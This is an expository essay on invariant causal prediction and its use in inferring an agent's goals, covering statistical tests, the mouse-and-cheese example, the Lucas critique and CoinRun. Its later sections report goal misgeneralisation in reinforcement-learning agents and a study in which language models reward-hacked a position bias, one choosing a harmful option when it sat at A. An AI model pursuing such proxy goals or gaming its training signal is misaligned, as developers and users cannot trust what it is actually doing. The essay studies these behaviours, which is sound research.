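In 2018, Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no useful test of conditional independence, given a continuous variable, can avoid making assumptions about the shape of the relationship. If such a test wrongly rejects with probability at most α whatever the distribution of the data, then it also rejects with probability at most α when the hypothesis is false. At α = 0.05, the test is no better at detecting a false hypothesis than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

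The hospital wards illustrate the reason. Suppose patients in ward 2 are sicker than patients in ward 1 at any given dose, so {dose} is not invariant. Suppose we then change the tenth decimal place of every dose to make it even in ward 1 and odd in ward 2. The doses are practically the same as before, but the ward can now be determined from the exact dose. Knowing the ward therefore adds nothing to knowing the dose, so severity is independent of the ward given the dose, and the hypothesis is true.

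A test that is valid for every distribution must accept the hypothesis for the altered data at least 95 percent of the time. Unless the test uses the tenth decimal place, it can't distinguish the altered data from the original data, so it must accept the false hypothesis for the original data just as often. A test that did use the tenth decimal place would fail to detect the same alteration in the eleventh.

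Nobody expects real doses to contain such a code, but a useful test has to rule out such cases by assumption, for example that severity changes smoothly with dose. Heinze-Deml and colleagues say that their tests all assume the target depends on the predictors in a "simple" way. Testing the empty set needs no such assumption, because there is no predictor to hold fixed. If the ward makes no difference to severity, shuffling the ward labels gives data that were just as likely as the real data, so comparing the real data with many shuffled versions gives a valid test.

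### Three practical tests

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six kinds of test, each of which can miss certain differences between environments.

The residual test is a nonlinear version of the pooled test that Peters and colleagues used. It fits one flexible curve to the data from all environments and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in each. It assumes that the noise is additive and has the same spread at every value of the predictors.

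Even with unlimited data, comparing pooled residuals can fail to detect a change in slope. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = X₁ + U is an imprecise measurement of X₁. The variances of X₁ and U are 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other, so the slope of Y on X₂ is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The pooled slope is 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The test accepts {X₂} as well as {X₁}, so the method reports nothing.

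Another test predicts the target with and without the environment label, and rejects the set if the label improves the predictions. It cannot detect an environment that changes only the spread of the target, because the label then does not change the best prediction.

For the fertility data, Heinze-Deml and colleagues used a test based on quantiles. In their simulations, the test used the pooled data to estimate three curves, below which 10, 50 and 90 percent of observations were expected to lie at any given values of the predictors. It then checked whether the share of observations above each curve was the same in every environment. If 25 percent of the African observations lay above the top curve but only 7 percent of the others did, the set of predictors would fail. The test can detect changes in spread as well as in the average, and it allows the spread to depend on the predictors.

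The quantile test assumes that the observations are independent, but a country's fertility rate usually changes little from one observation to the next. Heinze-Deml and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals by resampling the residuals in blocks of three consecutive observations, but the test makes no such adjustment. Treating similar observations as independent makes a test reject too often, so the true parents may have had less than a 90 percent chance of passing.

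*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) uses quantiles to estimate effects rather than to test sets of predictors. The method looks for coefficients that are the same in every environment at a chosen quantile. This can reveal a cause that affects extreme outcomes but has little effect on the average.

### How the tests did in simulations

Heinze-Deml and colleagues ran 27,478 simulations of a six-variable system with different functions, noise distributions, interventions and sample sizes. On average, all six kinds of test kept the probability of reporting a false cause just below the intended 5 percent.

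This doesn't show that the tests wrongly rejected the true parents only 5 percent of the time, because the method can still report no causes, or only true ones, after a wrong rejection.

The tests also had low power. The overlap between the reported set and the true parents, scored from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.4 for most methods. This average overstates their power, because two of the six variables have no parents, and a method gets a perfect score on those by reporting nothing. The best score was about a third for a variable with one parent and about a tenth for a variable with three.

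Power sometimes fell with more data, as it did for the variable with one parent when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000. A fitted curve is never exactly right, and its errors differ between environments because the predictors take different values in each. With enough data, the test detects these differences and rejects the true parent.

In a separate example, Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied 15 versions of the tests to the same data from a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, with X₂ as the target. Seven versions correctly reported X₁, and the other eight reported nothing. Four of those eight rejected every set, including the true one.

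The version of the residual test that fits the curves with an additive model and compares averages and variances was consistently the best or close to the best. Heinze-Deml and colleagues still recommend the linear method if there are strong reasons to think the relationship is linear, because it should have more power. Researchers who are unsure can try the linear method first and use a nonlinear one if the first rejects every set, but they must then halve α to allow for the two attempts.

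### Measuring the error rate directly

Patel measured how often a test rejects the true parents, which is the error rate that the guarantee depends on. The simulations used ten predictors, five environments and 2,000 observations. The target's dependence on its parents followed a straight line, a curve that keeps rising, or a curve that levels off. Each error rate comes from 150 trials and should be 5 percent.

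| Test | Error rate, straight line | Error rate, rising curve | Error rate, levelling curve | Detects a descendant added to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| groups with similar predicted targets | 49.3% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 81% |
| generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| flexible model, no groups | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 86% |
| flexible model, groups with similar predictors | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 28% |

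The first test predicts the target from the pooled data, groups observations with similar predictions, and compares the residuals between environments within each group. But observations with similar predictions can have very different predictor values. For example, an old patient with a low dose and a young patient with a high dose may have the same predicted severity. If one ward has more old patients and the other has more young ones, errors in the prediction model can look like a difference between the wards.

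Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure in the same paper as their theorem. The test regresses both the target and the environment on the predictors, then checks whether the residuals are correlated. It is valid only if both regressions are accurate enough. In Patel's simulations, the environments were so different that the predictors almost determined the environment, and the environment regression was not accurate enough. Patel attributes the failure to this lack of overlap rather than to the tuning, but a different tuning setting reduced the error rate from 100 to 13.3 percent, so the tuning mattered too.

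Patel chose the last test in the table. It fits a more flexible model, groups observations whose predictors are similar, and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance would produce. With 150 trials, rates of 6.0 and 6.7 percent are compatible with a true rate of 5 percent, while 8.7 percent is about two standard errors above that.

The chosen test detected an added descendant in only 28 percent of trials. This does little harm to the original method, because accepting a set with an added descendant does not remove any parent from the intersection. Rejecting sets that lack a parent matters more for finding causes, and every test in the table almost always did so.

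The proof of the coverage guarantee still works with the actual error rate in place of α. With an error rate of 8.7 percent, the method is guaranteed to name no false cause with probability at least 91.3 percent. With an error rate of 49.3 percent, that bound falls to 50.7 percent. The generalised covariance measure leaves no guarantee, but it rejected nearly everything in these simulations, so the method would mostly have reported nothing.

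### Why very different environments are harder to compare

Environments have to differ for the method to find anything, but large differences make the test less reliable. Suppose a predictor has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two hospital wards, and its averages in the two wards are 2 apart. Someone who knew a patient's value could guess the ward correctly 84 percent of the time, so there are still many similar patients to compare. If nine independent predictors all differ by this much, someone who knew all nine values could guess correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Almost no patient in one ward resembles a patient in the other, even though the values of each predictor overlap considerably between wards.

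The test then has to use its model of the relationship to extrapolate from one ward to the values found in the other. It can confuse an error in the model with a change in the target's mechanism, or miss a real change because the model fits it as part of the curve. Patel points out that no statistic can make up for the lack of overlap between the wards' data.

Continents have the same problem because child mortality in Europe is mostly far below that in Africa, so few African and European observations have similar rates. Smaller differences between environments would be easier to test, but would give less power to find causes.

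### Searching through the sets

With nine predictors, there are only 512 sets to test, but Patel also ran simulations with up to 2,000 predictors, where screening is unavoidable. In the simulations with 1,000 predictors, four of which were parents, Patel kept ten candidates and tested sets of up to four of them.

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the true parents but takes longer to search. When Patel kept six candidates, screening retained 46 percent of the true parents and left 56 nonempty sets to test. With 14 candidates, it retained 96 percent, but the number of sets rose to 1,470. The intersection of the accepted sets still contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run with 1,000 observations, although it contained none with 2,000. Patel attributes these errors to the test rejecting the true parents. Screening could also have contributed by dropping a true parent.

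*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find invariant sets quickly among many predictors if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof considers two environments and assumes that the researcher knows all the variances and covariances exactly, so lack of data is not an obstacle. The task is to decide whether any set of predictors has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments.

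Gu and colleagues show that this question is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof uses a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They turn any such puzzle into two environments with exactly as many invariant sets as the puzzle has solutions, so a fast way to detect invariant sets would also solve the puzzle quickly. The problem remains hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the right answer.

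Ordinary variable selection is also hard in the worst case, but the Lasso can quickly find a model that predicts well, even if it includes some wrong variables. Gu and colleagues prove that, again if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee reasonable predictions for the invariant model in general. These are worst-case results, so particular data sets may be much easier. Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method that penalises predictors whose relation to the target seems to vary, and prove that it finds the causal coefficients under additional conditions.

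Zhang and colleagues search more efficiently with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each predictor has an unknown that is 1 if the predictor is in the set and 0 if it is not. For two environments, the score of a set S is

I(S) = ‖β¹ − β²‖² + ρ(ν¹ − ν²)²,

where β¹ and β² are the regression coefficients in the two environments, ν¹ and ν² are the residual variances, and ρ sets their relative weight (1 by default). An invariant set has a score of zero.

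The test for whether a variable is a parent uses the lowest score among all the sets that leave it out. In the hospital example where only the doses differ, the sets without dose are ∅, which scores 144, and {temperature}, which scores about 0.025. Neither score is zero, so dose must be a parent. Among the sets without temperature, {dose} scores zero, so there is no evidence that temperature is a parent. With real data, a simulation based on the residuals determines how far above zero the lowest score has to be to count as evidence that the variable is a parent.

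This takes one search per variable, and a search doesn't have to examine every set. The solver first lets the unknowns take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the scores of a family of sets. If that limit is higher than the best score found so far, the solver discards the family.

In simulations with ten predictors, the new method and the original both avoided false causes in more than 95 percent of runs, and the new one found more true causes in a similar amount of time. The new method's guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples, and unlike the original, it has to divide α by the number of predictors.

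The exact search still slows down rapidly as the number of predictors grows, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a much faster search that adds or removes one predictor at a time until the score stops improving. In their comparison, it gave nearly the same estimates as the exact search, but it can miss the best set. In a test for parents, if the faster search misses an invariant set that leaves out temperature, the lowest score it finds may be high enough to make temperature falsely look like a parent. The exact solver can check for this by calculating how much lower the true minimum could be.

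The score also assumes a linear model, so in its current form it would not suit the fertility data. Zhang and colleagues describe an extension that replaces each predictor's straight line with a curve.

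## A mouse looking for cheese: what the target would be if the question is an agent's goal

Unlike the target in the fertility study, an agent's goal is not a recorded number that anyone can look up, so a researcher applying invariant causal prediction to it first has to decide which variable is the target. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example that illustrates the options.

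A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese when it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for choosing left.

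| World | Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

Moving the cheese flips the best choice, and so does reversing the slipping. Doing both leaves it unchanged. A mouse that knows p and q will therefore choose differently in different worlds, even though it likes cheese equally in all four.

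### What makes the mouse an agent

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The mouse meets this definition, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition, by Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends only on the system's actual behaviour, so it could include the rock. The definition also fails for a single left-or-right choice, which is already too short to compress.

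Whether a system is an agent can depend on what we include in it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process of training a program by reinforcement learning as an agent, but not, in general, the trained program, whose policy is frozen.

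### Mechanism variables

The ordinary causal graph for the mouse is choice → position → payoff, where the payoff is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which contains the settings of that variable's equation. The setting is p for position, q for the payoff, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice.

If we treat the settings as variables, we can draw arrows between them. To find them, an experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one mechanism and checks whether another responds. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 flips the decision rule, so an arrow runs from the payoff's mechanism to the mouse's rule. Changing p also flips the rule, so another arrow runs to it from the position's mechanism.

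These arrows appear only if the mouse knows about the change. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish interventions made before agents set their policies from those made afterwards. In their main example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whether to hire them without knowing how hard-working they are. If someone forces the worker to go to university after the firm has set its hiring rule, the firm still applies that rule. If the firm knows in advance that a lottery decides who goes, it can change its rule, because a degree is then no longer evidence of hard work.

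For the mouse, an intervention before the policy is set means moving the cheese and leaving it in the new place for many trials, so that the mouse can learn. An intervention afterwards means moving the cheese for a single trial once the mouse has formed a habit. The mouse still goes right, and its chance of success falls to 30 percent. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to agents that see only some of the interventions. A mouse that noticed the cheese had moved but not that the ice had changed would go left in world 4 and usually miss the cheese.

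Behaviour can also differ between environments when nothing else does. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium in the university example, where the worker's expected payoffs are 5, 4 and 3.5, so the same people in the same circumstances could behave differently. The mouse has a similar problem if p or q is exactly 0.5, because both choices are then equally good. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents break such ties in a fixed order, so they never switch without a reason.

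### Wanting something for itself or as a means

The mouse's rule responds to where the cheese is and to the ice, which affects the mouse's position. To find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut off each variable's effects and check whether the mouse still adapts.

Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on either side with equal probability each time. Position then has no effect on the chance of getting cheese, and the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is. It therefore values its position only as a means to the cheese. The payoff has no further effects to cut off, and the mouse adapts to changes in q, so it values the payoff for its own sake.

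A second check is to remove the effect of the mouse's choice. If the ice sends the mouse left or right at random whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. Its rule then stops responding to q, which confirms that the mouse was adapting to q because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that these checks correctly identify decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two are demanding: agents must choose optimally in every situation, and experimenters must be able to set any mechanism to any deterministic function, with the agents aware of the change.

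The result also depends on which variables the model includes, as it does in invariant causal prediction. If the researcher left out the payoff, position would have no recorded effects, and the procedure would identify position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The designer's goal is correct readings if the model includes whether the readings are correct, and the thermometer itself if it doesn't.

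*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure on related grounds. The procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model includes mechanism variables, although the models with and without them describe essentially the same system. It also assumes that some variables in the model represent the agent's utilities, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where a measure of degree would be more fitting.

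### Why linked mechanisms are a problem

Kenton and colleagues point out that arrows between mechanisms violate a common assumption, the independence of causal mechanisms. This assumption requires autonomy, and also that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Both requirements fail for the mouse. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and anyone who knows how slippery the ice is and sees the mouse go right can infer that the cheese is probably on the right.

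They conclude that methods based on this assumption suit only systems without agents, and that sociological data is a likely problem case. That casts some doubt on the college and fertility studies, since pupils partly choose whether to get a degree and couples how many children to have. If a degree were worth more in one group than in the other, pupils with the same test scores and family background might choose differently.

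Invariant causal prediction needs only the target's mechanism to stay the same, though, so the predictors' mechanisms can change in response to one another. Suppose the target is the mouse's position, the environments are worlds 1 and 2, and the mouse occasionally tries the other direction. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, but its position still matches its choice 75 percent of the time. Of the sets that can be formed from choice and payoff, only {choice} passes the invariance test, so the method correctly identifies the choice as the cause of the position. An agent among the predictors is therefore not a problem, but a target that is the agent's own decision, or that depends on its goal, is.

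### Three possible targets

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Peters and colleagues connect the mouse to invariant causal prediction. The three mappings below, and the verdicts on them, are inferences from combining their definitions.

| Target | Possible causes | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| the action: left or right | what the mouse senses before choosing | in the rule that turns sensations into choices |
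| the payoff: how good the outcome is for the mouse | the mouse's position and the cheese's location | in the equation for the payoff |
| the goal: what a trained mouse wants | features of its training | it is the target itself |

### The action as the target

Actions are easy to record, but treating the action as the target conflicts with the first assumption of invariant causal prediction, that no environment changes the target's mechanism. The mechanism of an action is the agent's decision rule, and by Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system is an agent only if some change in the effects of its actions would change that rule. The assumption can therefore hold for an agent only if the environments happen not to change its decision rule, or if the agent cannot adapt to them.

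In world 1 the mouse always goes right, and in world 2 it always goes left. No set of predictors makes these two patterns match, so every set fails and the method reports nothing. In both worlds 1 and 4, the mouse always goes right, so with this pair every set passes, including the empty one, and the method again reports nothing.

The mapping works better if the mouse senses what has changed and the researcher records it. Suppose the mouse can smell which side the cheese is probably on and can see whether the ice is ordinary or reversing. It then follows a fixed rule of going towards the smell on ordinary ice and away from it on reversing ice. If the environments differ only in how often each smell and each kind of ice occurs, the rule is the same in all of them, and the method can identify smell and ice as the causes of the choice.

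Knowing these two causes still doesn't reveal the goal. A mouse that hated cheese would make the opposite choice every time, and the method would return the same two causes. The two mice differ in the rule that links the causes to the choice, which the researcher would have to estimate separately. Even the full rule is ambiguous, because a mouse that loves cheese but mistakes each kind of ice for the other would behave exactly like one that hates cheese and identifies the ice correctly. Inferring the goal from the rule therefore requires an assumption about what the mouse believes.

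### Lucas's argument about economic policy

Economists ran into the problem of shifting decision rules in the 1970s, when forecasters used equations they had estimated for household spending and business investment to predict the effects of new government policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these equations describe people's decision rules. The best rule depends on how people expect prices, taxes and incomes to behave, and a new policy changes how these behave, so it also changes the equations. Lucas accepted that this seldom spoils short-term forecasts, so a model could have an excellent forecasting record and still be useless for comparing policies.

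One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates assumed that firms expect the credit to be permanent. But if they expect it to end soon, they have a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, introducing it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied, or somewhat less with realistic delays. The firms want to maximise their profits in both cases and differ only in what they expect.

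His model of inflation separates the stable part of behaviour from the part that shifts. When a producer's own price rises unexpectedly, the producer has to guess how much of the rise is specific to its market and how much is general inflation. In the model, a surprise rise in the general price level increases output with slope θβ. The factor β reflects technology and tastes, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later. The other factor,

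θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

is the share of a surprise that producers attribute to their own market. Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If τ² is 1 and a more erratic policy raises σ² from 1 to 3, θ falls from ½ to ¼. The slope halves, so a test comparing the two periods would reject invariance, even though β has not changed. Lucas expected β to be "reasonably stable" over time and between economies at a similar level of development.

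Lucas thought economists could predict how behaviour would shift only if people understood the new policy. If the government changes policy without announcing it, people work out the new pattern gradually, and in the meantime their behaviour follows neither the old rule nor the new one. The same is true of a mouse still learning where the cheese has gone. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure a decision rule only after learning has settled, which, strictly speaking, would take infinitely many trials.

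### The payoff as the target

Lucas's argument suggests looking beneath behaviour for the tastes that produce it, which for the mouse means making the payoff the target. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the cheese's location is part of the payoff's mechanism, so moving the cheese would count as an intervention on the target. Recording the location as a predictor easily fixes this. The payoff is then 1 if the mouse and the cheese are in the same square and 0 otherwise. That equation represents the mouse's liking for cheese, and it is the same in all four worlds.

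The other assumptions are plausible but not certain. Hunger could affect both where the mouse goes and how much it enjoys the cheese, so it would be a hidden common cause if nobody measured it. If the mice in one environment were better fed, hunger would also change the target's mechanism there.

Even if someone could observe the payoff directly, the mouse's skill would hide the payoff's causes. A mouse that has adapted to each world succeeds 70 percent of the time in all four. The payoff has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. Faithfulness fails because the mouse compensates for every change. The cancellation is exact only because the numbers are symmetric. If the cheese were on the left 80 percent of the time in world 2, the mouse would succeed 65 percent of the time there, and a large sample would reveal the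 difference. In general, the better an agent copes with changes, the less its payoff varies and the harder the payoff's causes are to find.

The experimenters can avoid this by changing the cheese or the ice without the mouse's knowledge. If the mouse has learned to go right in world 1, it then succeeds only 30 percent of the time in worlds 2 and 3. The method now rejects the empty set, and with data from worlds 1, 2 and 3 it identifies position and cheese location as the causes of the payoff. Kenton and colleagues' procedure instead requires agents to know about the changes, because it detects goals from how agents adapt to them.

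Invariant causal prediction cannot identify the mouse's goal because nobody outside the mouse can measure its payoff. An observer can record whether the mouse reaches the cheese, but using that as the payoff assumes that the mouse wants cheese. The method would report the mouse's position and the cheese's location for any mouse, even one that hated cheese, because those two variables determine whether it reaches the cheese. If the agent is a trained computer program, its engineers can log every reward they give it, but they wrote the reward function and already know what it depends on. The program may also have ended up pursuing something else. Payoffs can be inferred from an agent's choices under some conditions, but that requires different mathematics.

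In some systems the payoff's mechanism is not stable either. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers built the user model from data on past users, a change in how people react to content also changes how the reward is calculated. Two populations of users would then be two environments with different mechanisms for the target.

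### Are tastes stable?

Economists have long disputed whether people's tastes are stable. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared arguing about them to arguing about the Rocky Mountains. They present this as the preferable way to interpret the old saying about tastes. It has a practical appeal, because an economist who can say that tastes have changed can explain any behaviour. But an economist who insists that tastes are fixed can do so too, by supposing that some unobserved circumstance has changed. Similarly, anyone who tries to explain an agent's behaviour by its goal can account for any behaviour by supposing that either the goal or an unobserved circumstance has changed.

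In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) let the supposedly stable parameters in a model of the US economy drift over time, and found strong evidence that they did. The drift was in how firms set prices and how the central bank sets policy, so it isn't direct evidence that tastes change. But how often to change a price is itself a decision, and by Lucas's argument it should shift with inflation. A parameter can therefore be labelled "structural" and still contain someone's decision rule. Estimated tastes can also appear to change when no individual's tastes have, if the model treats a varied population as one typical household.

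A more direct approach is to change people's circumstances at random and measure their preferences. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) did this with a randomised programme that changed the opportunities open to people. They measured risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between individuals, contrary to the second half of Stigler and Becker's claim. Because assignment was random, people's preferences could not have determined which environment they were in. But the measures are based on what people do in an experiment, so they could pick up changes in beliefs as well as tastes.

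### The goal as the target

In the third mapping, the goal is an outcome that varies from mouse to mouse. Suppose researchers train many mice in different ways, and some learn to look for cheese while others learn to go right. Each mouse is one observation, the target is what it wants, and the predictors are features of its training, such as how often the cheese was on the right, how long the training lasted and how hungry the mouse was. The environments could be different laboratories. If the agent were a program instead of a mouse, each observation would be one training run.

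Adaptation is no longer an obstacle, because the target's mechanism is now the process by which training produces goals. Different training can give a mouse a different goal without changing that process. The timing also helps, because training comes before the goal it produces. But feedback is still possible if trainers watch a mouse and prolong its training until it seems to want the right thing. The mechanism also has to be the same in every laboratory, which would be doubtful if laboratories used different breeds of mouse, or networks with different designs.

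The main difficulty is measurement, because someone has to judge what each mouse wants. One test is to place the cheese on the left, let the mouse see it, and label the mouse a cheese-seeker if it goes left. Suppose a quarter of the mice slip. Suppose also that the judge in laboratory 1 sees which way each mouse tries to go, while the judge in laboratory 2 sees only where it ends up.

| Cheese during training | Mice that want cheese | Labelled cheese-seekers, laboratory 1 | Labelled cheese-seekers, laboratory 2 |
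|---|---|---|---|
| equally often on each side | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| always on the right | 20% | 20% | 35% |

Training produces goals in the same way in both laboratories, but the labels differ. The environment acts directly on the label, so the true cause fails the test. Usually every other set of predictors would fail too and the method would report no causes, but it can also report a false one. Suppose each laboratory bought its mazes from a different manufacturer, and the manufacturer is one of the predictors. Every set that includes the manufacturer passes, because no manufacturer's mazes appear in both laboratories and there is nothing to compare. All the other sets fail, so the method reports the manufacturer as a cause of what the mice want.

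A judge who makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere does much less harm. If both laboratories used the second judge, the figures would be 70 and 35 percent in both, and the true cause would pass. The mistakes would shrink the difference between the two kinds of training from 70 to 35 percentage points, so researchers would need more mice to detect it, but the method would be no more likely to name a false cause.

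The judge also mustn't know how each mouse was trained. A judge who expects mice from one kind of training to want cheese may label them that way in every laboratory. The relation between training and label would then be invariant, and the method would select the training as a cause even if it had no effect on the mice.

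## An agent trained to collect a coin: invariance in a policy that no longer changes

The mouse's choice is a poor target because the mouse changes its decision rule when the cheese moves. A trained neural network's policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, stays the same in every environment once engineers fix the network's weights. The engineers may still be wrong about what that rule is, and the best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun.

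### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

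They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its engineers rewarded. The reward was correct in every training level, but an agent heading for the coin would have received the same reward as one heading for the end.

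An agent that runs to the end of the level will still hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The coin may have had some influence on the agent in the original experiment, though, because that agent missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated for an agent that could not see it.

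Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further.

Agents trained in other games behaved similarly. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials. A third earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

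### Applying the method to the coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues did not use invariant causal prediction, but it is easy to apply to a simplified version of their experiment. The target is the place where the agent stops, and the predictors are the positions of the coin and the end wall. In the real game, touching the coin ends the level, so the coin affects where any agent stops, even one that ignores it. The simplified version assumes instead that the game continues after the agent touches the coin, and that the agent always runs to the wall.

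Using only training levels, we can make two environments, one with mostly short levels and one with mostly long levels. The average stopping place differs between them, so the empty set fails. The coin and the wall are in the same place, so either one predicts the stopping place perfectly, and {coin}, {wall} and {coin, wall} all pass. Their intersection is empty. Li and Goeman's bound still shows that at least one of the two is a cause.

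Moving the coin in one environment makes {coin} fail the invariance test. But if both environments have the same mix of short and long levels, the agent's stopping places have the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes. The method identifies the wall only if the distribution of the wall's position also differs between the two environments.

| Difference between the environments | Sets that pass | Reported |
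|---|---|---|
| level lengths | {coin}, {wall}, {coin, wall} | nothing |
| coin moved in one | ∅, {wall}, {coin, wall} | nothing |
| level lengths, and coin moved in one | {wall}, {coin, wall} | {wall} |

If the coin does attract the agent slightly, the method would also reject {wall} given a large enough sample, and would report both the wall and the coin as causes. The list would not show that the wall matters far more, although the coefficients would.

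### Going right or reaching the wall

The end wall is solid, so it would stop even an agent that always pressed "right". To distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time, which fits "go right".

The stopping place is a bad target for analysing this test. A permeable wall changes the equation for where the agent stops, which violates the first assumption of invariant causal prediction, but it leaves the policy unchanged. The action is therefore a better target. An agent trying to reach the wall would turn back after passing through it, so its action would depend on which side of the wall it was on. If an agent always pressed "right", no predictor would make any difference to its action, and the method would report nothing. (The real agent also jumps over obstacles, so they are among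 the causes of its actions.)

Besides the output that chooses actions, the network has a second output, the "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. An engineer who took this estimate as the target could find that the wall is one of its causes, even though the agent's actions showed no attempt to stay there. The estimate is easy to record, unlike the mouse's payoff, but it does not reveal what the policy pursues.

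Language models can learn equally simple rules. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions. They trained ten small open models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at option A, then tested them on 135 questions with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right. When trained with the correct answers in random positions, it chose A 33 percent of the time and got 67 percent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

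Suppose the target is the option a model chooses, the predictor is the position of the correct answer, and the environments differ in how often each position is correct. The method would identify the position of the correct answer as a cause if the model solves the problems, but it would identify no causes if the model always chooses A. A researcher who gets an empty result should therefore check whether the model's choice varies.

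Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a harmful option and honest work. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when it was at A and never when it was at B. If the harmful option had been tested only at A, the model would have seemed to prefer harm.

### Why a frozen policy meets the invariance assumption

At each step, a network like the CoinRun agent computes a probability for every action from its current input, and the program samples an action using those probabilities. If the predictors include every input, the distribution of the action given the predictors is the same in every environment, because the same weights compute it.

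Most of the other assumptions hold for similar reasons. An unmeasured variable can affect the action only through the inputs, which are all recorded, and the remaining randomness comes from the computer's random number generator. An action changes later images but not the image that led to it, so there is no feedback within a step. The researcher still has to use a valid statistical test and define the environments without using the agent's behaviour, such as whether it survived a level.

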